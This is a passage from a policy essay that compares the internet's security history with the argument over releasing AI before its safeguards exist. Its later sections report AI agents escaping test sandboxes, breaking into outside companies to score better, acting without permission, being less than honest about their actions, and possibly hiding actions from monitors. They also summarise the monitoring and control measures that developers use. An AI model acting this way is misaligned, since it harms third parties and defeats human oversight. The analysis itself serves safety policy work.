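| Colonial Pipeline ransomware, 2021 | Criminals logged in to a fuel company's private network with a stolen password, then scrambled its files and demanded payment | None |

Seven attacks are too few to give a meaningful percentage, and the result depends heavily on which attacks are included. The devices that attacked Dyn could send traffic from their own addresses, while the attack on GitHub depended on forged ones. If the table had included only one of these two floods, source address checks would have looked either useless or decisive, depending on which one it was.

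Robert Morris, who wrote the worm, had earlier worked out how to guess TCP's starting numbers, but the worm didn't need that trick. It spread partly by sending a Unix service more text than the program had reserved memory for. This flaw, known as a buffer overflow, let the excess text overwrite neighbouring memory and make the machine run the worm's instructions. The worm also logged in from infected machines to others that trusted them. Those connections carried true source addresses, so a source check would have let them through, and an encrypted network would have delivered the worm intact.

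In a 2026 post to a mailing list on internet history, Greg Skinner credits the worm with making internet engineers more conscious of security, though a secured network would not have stopped it.

Two of the later attacks got past encryption that was already in place. Colonial's private network encrypted its connections, but the criminals had a valid password for an old account that required only a password. The copy of MyEtherWallet had no valid certificate, so browsers displayed a warning, but some users clicked past it and lost a total of about $150,000 in cryptocurrency. Phishing is harder still for a network to prevent, because a criminal can get a genuine certificate for a misleading name, and the victim then types the password into an encrypted page.

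### The password thefts and the testimony

The password thefts are the hardest case to classify because a government official told Congress that the internet was not to blame for them. According to ASSIST, the Defense Department's incident response team, the thefts had been going on since at least mid-December 1993 and affected every MILNET host that accepted remote connections. Within one week in early 1994, the evidence went from a few isolated reports to signs that intruders might have compromised tens of thousands of systems, according to USENIX's *CERT advisories*.

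The CERT Coordination Center, a team at Carnegie Mellon University that handles internet security incidents, described the method. An intruder entered a machine through an unpatched flaw, took full control of it, and ran a program that recorded up to the first 128 keystrokes of every new file-transfer or remote-login session it could monitor. These usually included the name of the remote host and the user's account and password.

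On 22 March 1994 Lynn McNulty, who was in charge of computer security at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (formerly the National Bureau of Standards), told a House subcommittee that the vulnerabilities were in "host systems, not the Internet itself" (McNulty 1994, *Security on the Internet*). He compared the internet to a highway and the hosts to shops whose owners had left the doors open. He said the intruders had got in because administrators had not secured their machines, and the stolen passwords were useful only because sites let people use the same password repeatedly. Encryption at the network layer would not have helped, he added, because the intruders were listening inside the compromised machines, at a point where messages were readable.

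That last claim is true only of the compromised machine's own sessions. *Network Monitoring Attacks*, a bulletin about the same thefts, explains that the program read every packet on the local network, including those meant for other machines. Suppose an Ethernet connected 50 machines, and each machine's users made a total of ten logins a day to outside hosts. An intruder on one machine could collect 500 passwords a day. If every machine had encrypted its sessions end to end, the intruder would have got only the ten passwords from the compromised machine, or 2%.

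CERT-NL, a Dutch response team, pointed out that the captured passwords were for accounts "on other systems". Each one therefore gave the intruders a possible way into another machine, where they could listen for more passwords. Encryption would have reduced both the number of passwords lost in each break-in and the number of later break-ins. It would not have required certificates, because the program only listened, and a key exchange that didn't verify identities would have been enough to defeat it.

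McNulty may have been thinking of encryption on the lines between switches, like the DES encryption once planned for MILNET. If so, he was right, because packets would still have been readable on the local network where the intruders were listening. But encryption in the hosts would have protected the packets there, and the IETF published a standard for doing this the following year.

His point about passwords is better. Sites that used one-time passwords lost nothing to the listeners, and no internet protocol required reusable ones. But one-time passwords protect only the login. In January 1995, the CERT Coordination Center's *IP Spoofing Attacks and Hijacked Terminal Connections* warned that intruders were taking over other people's terminal connections, which can happen after the user has given the password.

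McNulty's own testimony also weakens his distinction between the internet and its hosts. He told the subcommittee that most systems arrived with insecure settings, and that it was unrealistic to expect ordinary users to have a system administrator's skills. If so, it was a mistake to leave each owner to find a replacement for the standard remote-login program, which sent passwords in readable form. Although owners were to blame for systems they left open, the standards were largely to blame for the readable passwords.

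Making encryption available did not end password theft. SSH had offered encrypted remote login since 1995, yet the CERT Coordination Center's *Distributed Network Sniffer* (1999) describes intruders still collecting passwords in October 1999 by running network-listening programs on several machines at once.

### The encrypted web and the causes of breaches

The web provides a rough test of how much harm encryption prevents, because most of its traffic went from readable to encrypted within a few years. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS rose from about 30–45% of page visits in Google's Chrome browser in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. The latest figures, in TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), count requests instead of page visits on the network of Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. The September data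 are provisional.

The best-known count of breaches is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers more than 22,000 confirmed cases from October 2024 to November 2025. Its figures for how intruders first got in leave out breaches that began with staff errors or misuse.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Web requests from people that used encryption, July–September 2026 | 98.9% |
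| All web requests that used encryption, including automated ones | 95.1% |
| Breaches that began with a software flaw | 31% |
| Breaches that began with phishing | 16% |
| Breaches that began with the misuse of passwords or other credentials | 13% |
| Breaches that began with pretexting, in which the attacker tricks someone during a live conversation | 6% |
| Breaches that involved ransomware | 48% |

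Break-ins have continued even though nearly the whole web is now encrypted, and listening to network traffic is not among their leading causes. Stolen passwords remain important. *2026 Verizon DBIR*, by Ucar, whose company sells security training and supplied some of Verizon's data, reports that they appear at some stage in 39% of breaches. But criminals now have ways to get passwords without listening to traffic, such as fake login pages and malicious software on the victim's computer.

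The figures don't measure how many breaches encryption prevented, though, because they are shares of the breaches that still happen. Suppose there would have been 140 breaches without encryption, 40 of them through eavesdropping and 31 through software flaws. Software flaws would have caused 22% of the total. If encryption prevented all 40 cases of eavesdropping, software flaws would cause 31% of the remaining 100, even though they caused no more breaches than before. The table would be the same if there would have been only those 100 breaches without encryption and it had prevented none.

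Counting methods also affect the shares. Credential abuse fell from 22% the year before, but TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* attributes part of that drop to Verizon's decision to count pretexting separately.

The breach count also misses some of the harm most relevant here. Someone who copies traffic from a cable usually leaves no trace, so the victim has nothing to report. Floods mostly count as incidents, not breaches, because they rarely expose data. The count also gives every breach the same weight, however large the loss. Ucar cites an estimate that the 2025 ransomware attack on Jaguar Land Rover alone caused £1.9 billion in losses, but he doesn't say how the attackers got in, so it's unclear from his account whether a better network would have helped.

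Attacks on the few remaining unencrypted connections suggest what encryption prevents elsewhere. Thompson and colleagues write that software for hijacking these connections is readily available, and that attackers have used them to compromise people's devices in a targeted attack. A single unencrypted visit to a website can be enough to compromise a device. If the whole web had stayed unencrypted, criminals would probably have used this method much more.

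### Faulty software

Steven Bellovin, who catalogued the weaknesses of TCP/IP in 1989, has long argued that the main cause of security failures is faulty software. Encryption can ensure that a message arrives unaltered, but it can't make the receiving program handle the message safely. If a server has a buffer overflow, an attacker can exploit it over an encrypted connection, and the encryption may hide the attack from a firewall.

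Recent data support him. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*, Verizon found that the five most common weaknesses in the US government's list of known exploited flaws include a type of buffer overflow and other memory errors. The 1988 worm relied on the same kind of mistake. Organisations also fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier.

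In a 2010 column, Bruce Schneier called cryptography "singularly ill-suited" to the main network security problems of the day, including traffic floods, viruses, worms, identity theft and break-ins. He revisited the column in June 2026 in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*. He explains that the mathematics of cryptography strongly favours the defender, because a longer key burdens the attacker far more than the user. Software gives the defender no such advantage, because people keep finding new flaws as old ones are repaired. He also points out that cryptography has to run as software on a computer that somebody has to configure, and that the software, the computer and its configuration each add weaknesses.

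In an early attempt to encrypt remote login, some versions of Berkeley's Telnet program could encrypt a session using keys from Kerberos. The CERT Coordination Center warned that a flaw in the program let anyone who captured the packets decrypt them easily. The design was sound and the key system worked, but an eavesdropper could still read users' passwords. If TCP/IP had included encryption from the start, some manufacturers would surely have made similar mistakes.

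Schneier's list goes a little too far in including attacks on the domain name system and the theft of credit card numbers. Digital signatures can expose forged answers from the name system, and encryption protects card numbers as they cross the network, though not in a shop's database. He also accepts that cryptography is necessary and prevents some attacks and some forms of mass surveillance. So his argument is mainly against expecting too much of encryption, and isn't a reason to leave encryption out.

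### Surveillance and tracing

Of the later harms, early encryption would probably have reduced surveillance the most. Documents leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed that the NSA and GCHQ were copying huge amounts of traffic from communications cables. Some of it came from the then-unencrypted links between Google's data centres. The agencies could collect traffic first and decide later whose messages to read. If ordinary traffic had been encrypted, most of what they copied would have been unreadable. To read more, they would have had to break into computers, interfere with individual connections, or obtain the data from the companies that held it.

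A secured network would not have ended surveillance. Packet headers would still have shown which hosts were communicating, and a court could still have ordered an email company to hand over a customer's messages. But targeting people one at a time takes much more effort than recording everyone, and investigators often have to justify it to a judge. Verizon's figures don't count the harm from surveillance, so they can't be used to dismiss it.

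The benefit for tracing attackers would have been smaller. A truthful source address identifies a machine, which may belong to another victim. McNulty noted in 1994 that intruders covered their tracks by moving from system to system. Investigators who followed a packet from the Dyn attack to its source would have found a hijacked camera. The owner's internet provider could then have disconnected it, but finding the attacker would have required records from the machines that controlled the camera.

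Address checks would have helped more with floods like the one against GitHub. The attackers sent requests with GitHub's address forged as the source, so records on the servers that replied did not identify the attackers.

Encryption and address checks would also have brought their benefits at different times. Nearly all web page visits were encrypted by about 2020, so starting earlier would mainly have protected traffic in the preceding decades. Many networks still don't check addresses, so a rule requiring checks that took hold in the 1980s could still be preventing floods today.

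## What the history implies for releasing AI before its safeguards

People arguing about AI keep returning to the internet's history because defaults set in the 1980s have lasted for decades. One policy, called deploy-first here, is to release a technology and add safeguards as use shows which are needed. The other, safeguards-first, is to withhold the technology until stated protections exist.

### Writers who use the comparison

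Most writers who bring up the internet want AI safeguards in place before release. Mike Rogers, who ran the NSA from 2014 to 2018, told a conference at Vanderbilt that AI engineers should build in security during development rather than add it afterwards. When people built today's networks, he said in remarks reported by Lyons, "we did not consider defensibility, redundancy, and resilience as core design characteristics". He is only half right, because Clark's 1988 list of design goals omits security but puts survivability first, so the designers cared most about resilience. The NSA had also considered defence carefully, but mainly for the government's own networks.

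Venture in Security's *We have already failed to secure AI* compares the web, where "security was seen as an afterthought", to old houses in an earthquake zone. Strengthening such a house can be very expensive, usually leaves it weaker than a new one, and doesn't raise its price, so owners skip it. The comparison fits source address validation, because the provider pays for it and strangers benefit, but it fits HTTPS badly because shops and banks had good reasons to want it.

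Two other writers blame commercial incentives. Upwind's *We've Been Here Before and We Knew It Was Coming* says, "Speed to market is rewarded and security friction is penalized." The MSP Summit's *AI Security Crisis* recalls the browser wars of the 1990s, when "everyone pushed to be first, even if this meant forgoing security". Upwind is a security vendor and the MSP Summit is a trade event, so both have a stake in the subject. But today's AI companies are more like the browser companies of the 1990s than the ARPANET's researchers, who had a sponsor and no customers to lose.

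Writers who draw a more favorable lesson from this history mostly describe how the protections arrived. *The Security Evolution of Core Technologies*, by projectvail, recounts that email began without encryption, sender checks or spam filters and now has all three. It attributes the change to "email becoming unusable without security". An article in *Communications of the ACM* praises the internet because "new networks could join without re-architecting the whole system", but one of its examples of a smooth addition, address translation, interfered with IPsec for years.

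In MIT CSAIL's *What the Internet Can Teach Us About AI*, Clark says "without apology" that the internet's benefits have outweighed "the bad parts". He also regrets that the designers created no protocol for routing money, which left companies such as Facebook to solve the problem in their own way and build empires on the solution. None of these remarks alone establishes a rule that companies should release AI before its safeguards exist.

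### The case for deploying first

OpenAI calls its version of this policy iterative deployment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in a 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, that releasing a series of gradually stronger systems gives people and institutions time to adapt, and means that nobody has only one chance to get everything right. The company can also learn how people use and misuse each system before it releases the next.

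The internet's history supports the claim that people discover the real threats to a system once it is in use. In the 1970s, the designers' advisers were thinking about wiretappers, not flooding attacks or fraud.

A second argument is that early safeguards are immature. Needham and Schroeder's public-key protocol had a flaw that went undiscovered for 17 years. In AI, some of the best support for this argument comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who now wants the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently on their own, and weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying their alignment (whether they behave as people intend) felt to him like studying human psychology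 by experimenting on bacteria, whereas he calls today's models a "gold mine of insight".

That argument shows that somebody had to build stronger models before anyone could learn to make them safe, but not that the public had to have them. Developers can discover some threats only when millions of people use a system, but they can find others in their own laboratories.

The third argument is that a company that waits loses customers to a rival that doesn't, and then has less influence over how the industry behaves. Even critics of OpenAI accept that this pressure is real. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi predicts "dramatic competitive pressures to compromise" on the company's plans to keep people in control of AI agents.

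### The case for safeguards first

The case against releasing AI before its safeguards is that early adoption locks in the defaults and later repairs stall. The internet has plenty of examples of both, including routers that shipped with the source address check turned off and networks that still lack it.

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324. The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wrote, in a sentence Reece (2026) quotes, that society might need a way to "buy time to address emerging risks" and to improve its security and oversight. They wanted the US government to help develop the technical and legal means of doing so, but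 did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi argues more sharply than the signers did that if nobody lays the groundwork in advance, companies and governments will be unable to coordinate when they need to, or will have to use much worse methods. The internet's engineers could force a change on every host in 1983, but they had lost that ability by 1995.

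Amodei went further in September, after concluding that AI's growing ability to help build its successors could outrun people's ability to control it. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that governments then try to coordinate globally. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment.

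OpenAI's contribution that month was "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training". A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting. As Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, explain, the method comes from safety-critical industries. OpenAI's guidelines cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and an automated grader rewards good results. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main practices:

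- Clean up the training tasks, so that the grader doesn't reward a model for cheating.
- Measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and stop if the rate passes a set limit.
- Keep the model's written reasoning hidden from the grader, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it from the people and programs monitoring it.
- Use strong models to look for ways out of the sandbox, the closed environment in which training takes place.
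- Store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
- Monitor agents live, with alerts that can pause a training run automatically.

OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. A strict rule that safeguards must come before release would therefore be hard to apply, because safety cases are the best-developed form of the proof it would require.

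Neither company now takes an absolute position on whether safeguards must come before release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) already required adequate safeguards before deploying any system with "High" capability in areas such as cybersecurity. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Amodei wanted a law to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Yet he called a full stop "infeasible and undesirable". The companies disagree less about whether some safeguards should come first than about which ones and who decides that they are good enough.

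These companies base their arguments on how AI systems behave. The comparisons with TCP/IP in the four tests that follow are the author's, not the companies'.

### Rivalry

Competition between networks is a weak excuse for the security gaps in TCP/IP. None of its civilian rivals lost because of too much security, and the military's AUTODIN II suffered because its unusually demanding design was slow to certify. AI companies face much more direct competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls their situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

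Anthropic's own rules show the effect. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out safeguards that the company must add as its models become more capable. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

The new condition is understandable for one company, but it works badly if every company adopts it. Suppose company A is six weeks ahead of B, and B is four weeks ahead of C. A can pause for up to six weeks and still be first. B and C can't pause at all, because neither is in first place. How long anyone in the industry can pause then depends on the gap between first and second place, which is usually small and disappears when competition is fiercest. If all three had to stop for six weeks, none would lose its place.

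Events that autumn complicate the story. Anthropic delayed the early training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the delays "costly" and that no particular incident had prompted them. OpenAI had already withheld a finished candidate, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was less honest than its predecessor about its actions and went ahead with tasks without permission. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post on the blog thezvi, suggests that Anthropic was now in a position to hold back as well, since it had the lead.

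So rivalry seems to limit how long caution can last, but it doesn't make caution impossible, contrary to what the simplest deploy-first argument implies. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help develop the next one. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days and attributes the difference to competition and investors. Anthropic may lengthen the wait later.

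A common rule would deal with this problem better than early release does. On the same day as Anthropic's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared standards that would set limits on capability and require companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate before exceeding those limits. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they argued that such standards would let companies keep building better models without penalising the careful companies. The ARPANET's 1983 switchover followed a common rule, and no site gained by refusing. The Defense Department could enforce that rule by disconnecting a host, but OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would enforce its limits.

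### Cheap protections

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test of their hacking skills and reached the open internet. To score better on the test, they broke into at least two outside companies that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

Other developers soon disclosed similar failures. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" by a testing firm for letting its model reach the internet, where it hacked another company. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had got into three companies the previous May, in one case by guessing passwords.

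The parallel with source address validation is close. Whoever runs the test can block its route to the internet where traffic leaves, and this mainly protects strangers who don't know about the test. A safer default also prevents mistakes like misconfigured tests. The AI companies have less of an excuse than the engineers of 1983, who had not yet seen anyone flood a network with forged packets. The companies were testing these models because they already suspected that the models could hack.

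OpenAI has since adopted an obvious rule that it could have reached before July. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that, given the current state of alignment and monitoring, the responsible approach is to train its most advanced models with no live internet access.

The rule has been hard to follow, though. In September, two months after the first escape, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training and set teams of agents to attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and escaped from sandboxes, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Its maintainers had corrected the mistake in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but had not issued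 a new version, so anyone using the published version still had the flaw in the autumn.

Some protections take substantial resources, such as OpenAI's monitoring of its models as they work. One program inspects their internal activity at every step and passes anything suspicious to an automated investigator, and staff should get an alert within 30 minutes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this adds about 20% to the computing required by the activity it monitors, and that the tighter security has caused significant costs and delays. A source address check on a slow minicomputer would have added about 1.5% to the time needed to send a keystroke. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that monitoring is a substantial burden and that the address check would not have been.

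All these incidents happened during testing or training, so withholding the models from the public would have prevented none of them. If safeguards are to come first, they have to be in place before training and internal use, not only before release.

### Changing a system after release

Clark and his colleagues lost the ability to change the internet's protocols because nobody owned them. Most leading AI models have owners, who run them on their own computers and answer customers' requests without giving them a copy of the model. Other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, and anyone can then download and run those models.

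| | Hosted model | Published weights | TCP/IP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change it | The company that runs it | Everyone who has a copy, separately | Every manufacturer and network, separately |
| Can somebody withdraw the old version? | Yes | No | Only an authority over every host, as in 1983 |
| What a late safeguard protects | Every user at once | Users who choose to install it | Often very little until many others have it |

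Retrofitting safeguards to a hosted model is much easier than the history of TCP/IP suggests. OpenAI can add a filter in the afternoon and have it apply to every conversation by evening. If engineers in 1996 had been able to do the same, forged packets would have been a brief nuisance. This is the best argument for deploying first, but the internet's history gives it little support because it depends on a difference between the two cases.

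Published weights are harder to withdraw than TCP/IP. The internet's operators could stop accepting the old host protocol, but nobody can make strangers delete weights they have downloaded. Users can also remove the developer's safeguards. Anthropic has warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but in its statement on open weights, quoted by Willison, it says it "has never advocated for a ban" on them. The case for putting safeguards first is clearest for open weights, because the developer can't correct a mistake after release. However, withholding the weights prevents outsiders from studying and improving them.

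If someone steals a hosted model's weights, they can publish the model against its owner's will. The owner's ability to fix problems after release therefore depends on protecting the weights from the start. Anthropic is using part of its six-week delay to set up computing systems that protect them better.

Businesses are giving AI agents passwords, access to files and permission to act, and they are building their procedures around those permissions. An AI company can change its model overnight, but it can't rewrite its customers' procedures, so if the defaults are too generous, tightening them later will break things that customers depend on. Berkeley's trusted-host files caused the same problem, because administrators could delete them only by making everyone type passwords again. Upwind makes a related point when it praises security staff who try to join decisions about AI "before the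 keys are handed over".

AI has made retrofitting the internet's encryption more urgent. On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other US bodies said AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. The NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer methods (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies also said the discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat". An official would not identify the companies, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, and outsiders cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are.

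Both sides can cite this episode. The companies found the weaknesses and warned the government privately, which gives defenders a head start. But thousands of organisations will have to replace their ciphers separately, and that will be slow because nobody owns the whole system. An AI company can't speed this up by withdrawing its own model.

### Whether the harm can be repaired

Releasing a technology before its safeguards works only if people survive the failures from which they learn what to fix. Email users put up with years of spam before they got filters. Most of the internet's other failures were also bearable. Users can change a stolen password, and a website overwhelmed by a flood of requests comes back online, though traffic that a spy copied in 1990 can't be made secret again.

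The July attack looks like a bearable failure. Amodei says that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which is embarrassing but not catastrophic. A supporter of deploy-first could fairly say that a small accident has produced the learning the policy promises. OpenAI rebuilt its research systems, rivals looked for similar failures of their own, and the accident made all of them take the danger more seriously than any essay had.

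Amodei draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks a swarm with the same faults but greater abilities could have caused catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, such a swarm could take over much of the world's computing with a persistent network of hijacked machines, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. His forecast is weak evidence about what will happen. He has published no calculation to support it, and although he sees more of the evidence than most people, he also runs a company that new rules would affect.

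A rough calculation shows how much the case for early release depends on the size of the possible disaster. Suppose a year's delay would cost society $50 billion in lost benefits, and early release carries some chance of a disaster costing $500 billion. Early release is then worthwhile only if that chance is below 10%. If the disaster would cost $50 trillion, the limit falls to 0.1%. These figures are invented, and they leave out the value of what people learn from early use. But that value also shrinks as the disaster grows, because people can do little with what they learn if they can't recover in time to apply it.

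OpenAI's 2025 framework singles out a capability for advance preparation if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The areas it tracks are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI therefore accepts that learning from use is the wrong method for some harms, although outsiders may doubt whether it identifies those harms correctly. Someone designing an internet protocol in 1978 would have had trouble naming any risk that was instantaneous or irremediable.

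Delay can also harm people. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Wendy Hall, who helped build some of the web's foundations, asked The Independent to imagine the Covid pandemic without an internet. If adding security had delayed the internet by ten years, people would have been harmed without knowing what they were missing. The same would be true if delaying AI delayed a medicine it could have found sooner.

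### What has changed since October 2026

OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, 11 days after it stopped. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, reported on a pilot review of its internal systems from earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

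In November OpenAI described a staged procedure, with one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before it reaches customers. OpenAI would still learn gradually, but much of the learning would happen inside the company. This is probably the most sensible compromise between the two policies, as long as the reviewers can stop a model from moving to the next stage.

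Amodei says Anthropic used its delay to move staff to safety work and to find and fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own internal systems. The count doesn't show how serious they were, but the work partly answers his 2023 question about how the time in a pause would be used, since there was evidently plenty to do.

The US government has relied on promises. On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have independent board members oversee the results. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord carries no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise it, and sets no technical standard for the audits.

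At a meeting on 3 December, the companies accepted deadlines of 31 December 2026 for hiring an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for having minimum standards for internal controls in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Their board committees should also have met by the end of January. A federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities at about the same time, 120 days after its creation, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

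No federal audit law makes these dates binding. The administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping legislation, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and is investigating several AI companies, has warned them against using safety to lobby for rules that would keep out competitors. His worry resembles Diffie's that the operators of a secured internet could have excluded newcomers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, nevertheless asks for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced models.

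Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a joint standards body early in 2027. The article in Communications of the ACM had called for an AI equivalent of the IETF, but the IETF is a discouraging model for enforcement. It published a requirement for IPsec in IPv6 but had no way to make anyone turn IPsec on.

Any such body will also need something to measure. OpenAI suggests basing capability limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its chief scientist admits that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss some kinds of improvement. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code. AI has no equally simple version of the test for campus networks, where sending one forged packet would have shown whether a campus checked source addresses.

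### Rules that each side can draw

Supporters of releasing AI before its safeguards can argue from the internet's history that a safeguard designed before anyone has used the system may guard against the wrong attacker. Delaying release until protection is complete, or until the system has a certificate that takes years to obtain, is therefore unwise. Early safeguards should be easy to replace, as the internet's ciphers should have been. If the owner can withdraw a system, and its likely failures are visible and repairable, releasing it in stages is a reasonable way to learn.

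Someone who favours safeguards first can fairly draw different rules from this history. Simple protections that mainly benefit strangers should be on from the beginning, because few people will pay to add them later. A common rule should be imposed while a handful of organisations can still agree to it or be made to. It should cover what companies do and be testable by outsiders, since merely requiring companies to have a safeguard may achieve very little. Protection should come before release if the model's weights cannot be recalled or the harm cannot be repaired.

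The supporters of these two sets of rules disagree more than the rules themselves conflict. Most of the remaining disagreement is about facts that can't be learned from the internet's history, such as how soon a model could do irreparable damage and how reliably anyone could detect that beforehand.

The comparison also fails in other ways. By 1977 the internet's designers had a published cipher that met their needs, and their difficulty was getting it into use. Alignment has no equivalent. Researchers can't yet show that a model will behave as intended, so adding the safeguard first may mean waiting for someone to invent it. The internet also took decades to spread, whereas OpenAI withdrew the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra less than a month after Astra's release.

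AI also differs from the Internet in that the system itself can search for gaps in its safeguards. TCP/IP had many gaps, but a person like Morris had to find them, since a packet with a false address can't search for a router that will let it through. OpenAI's agents searched their own sandbox for a way out and found several.
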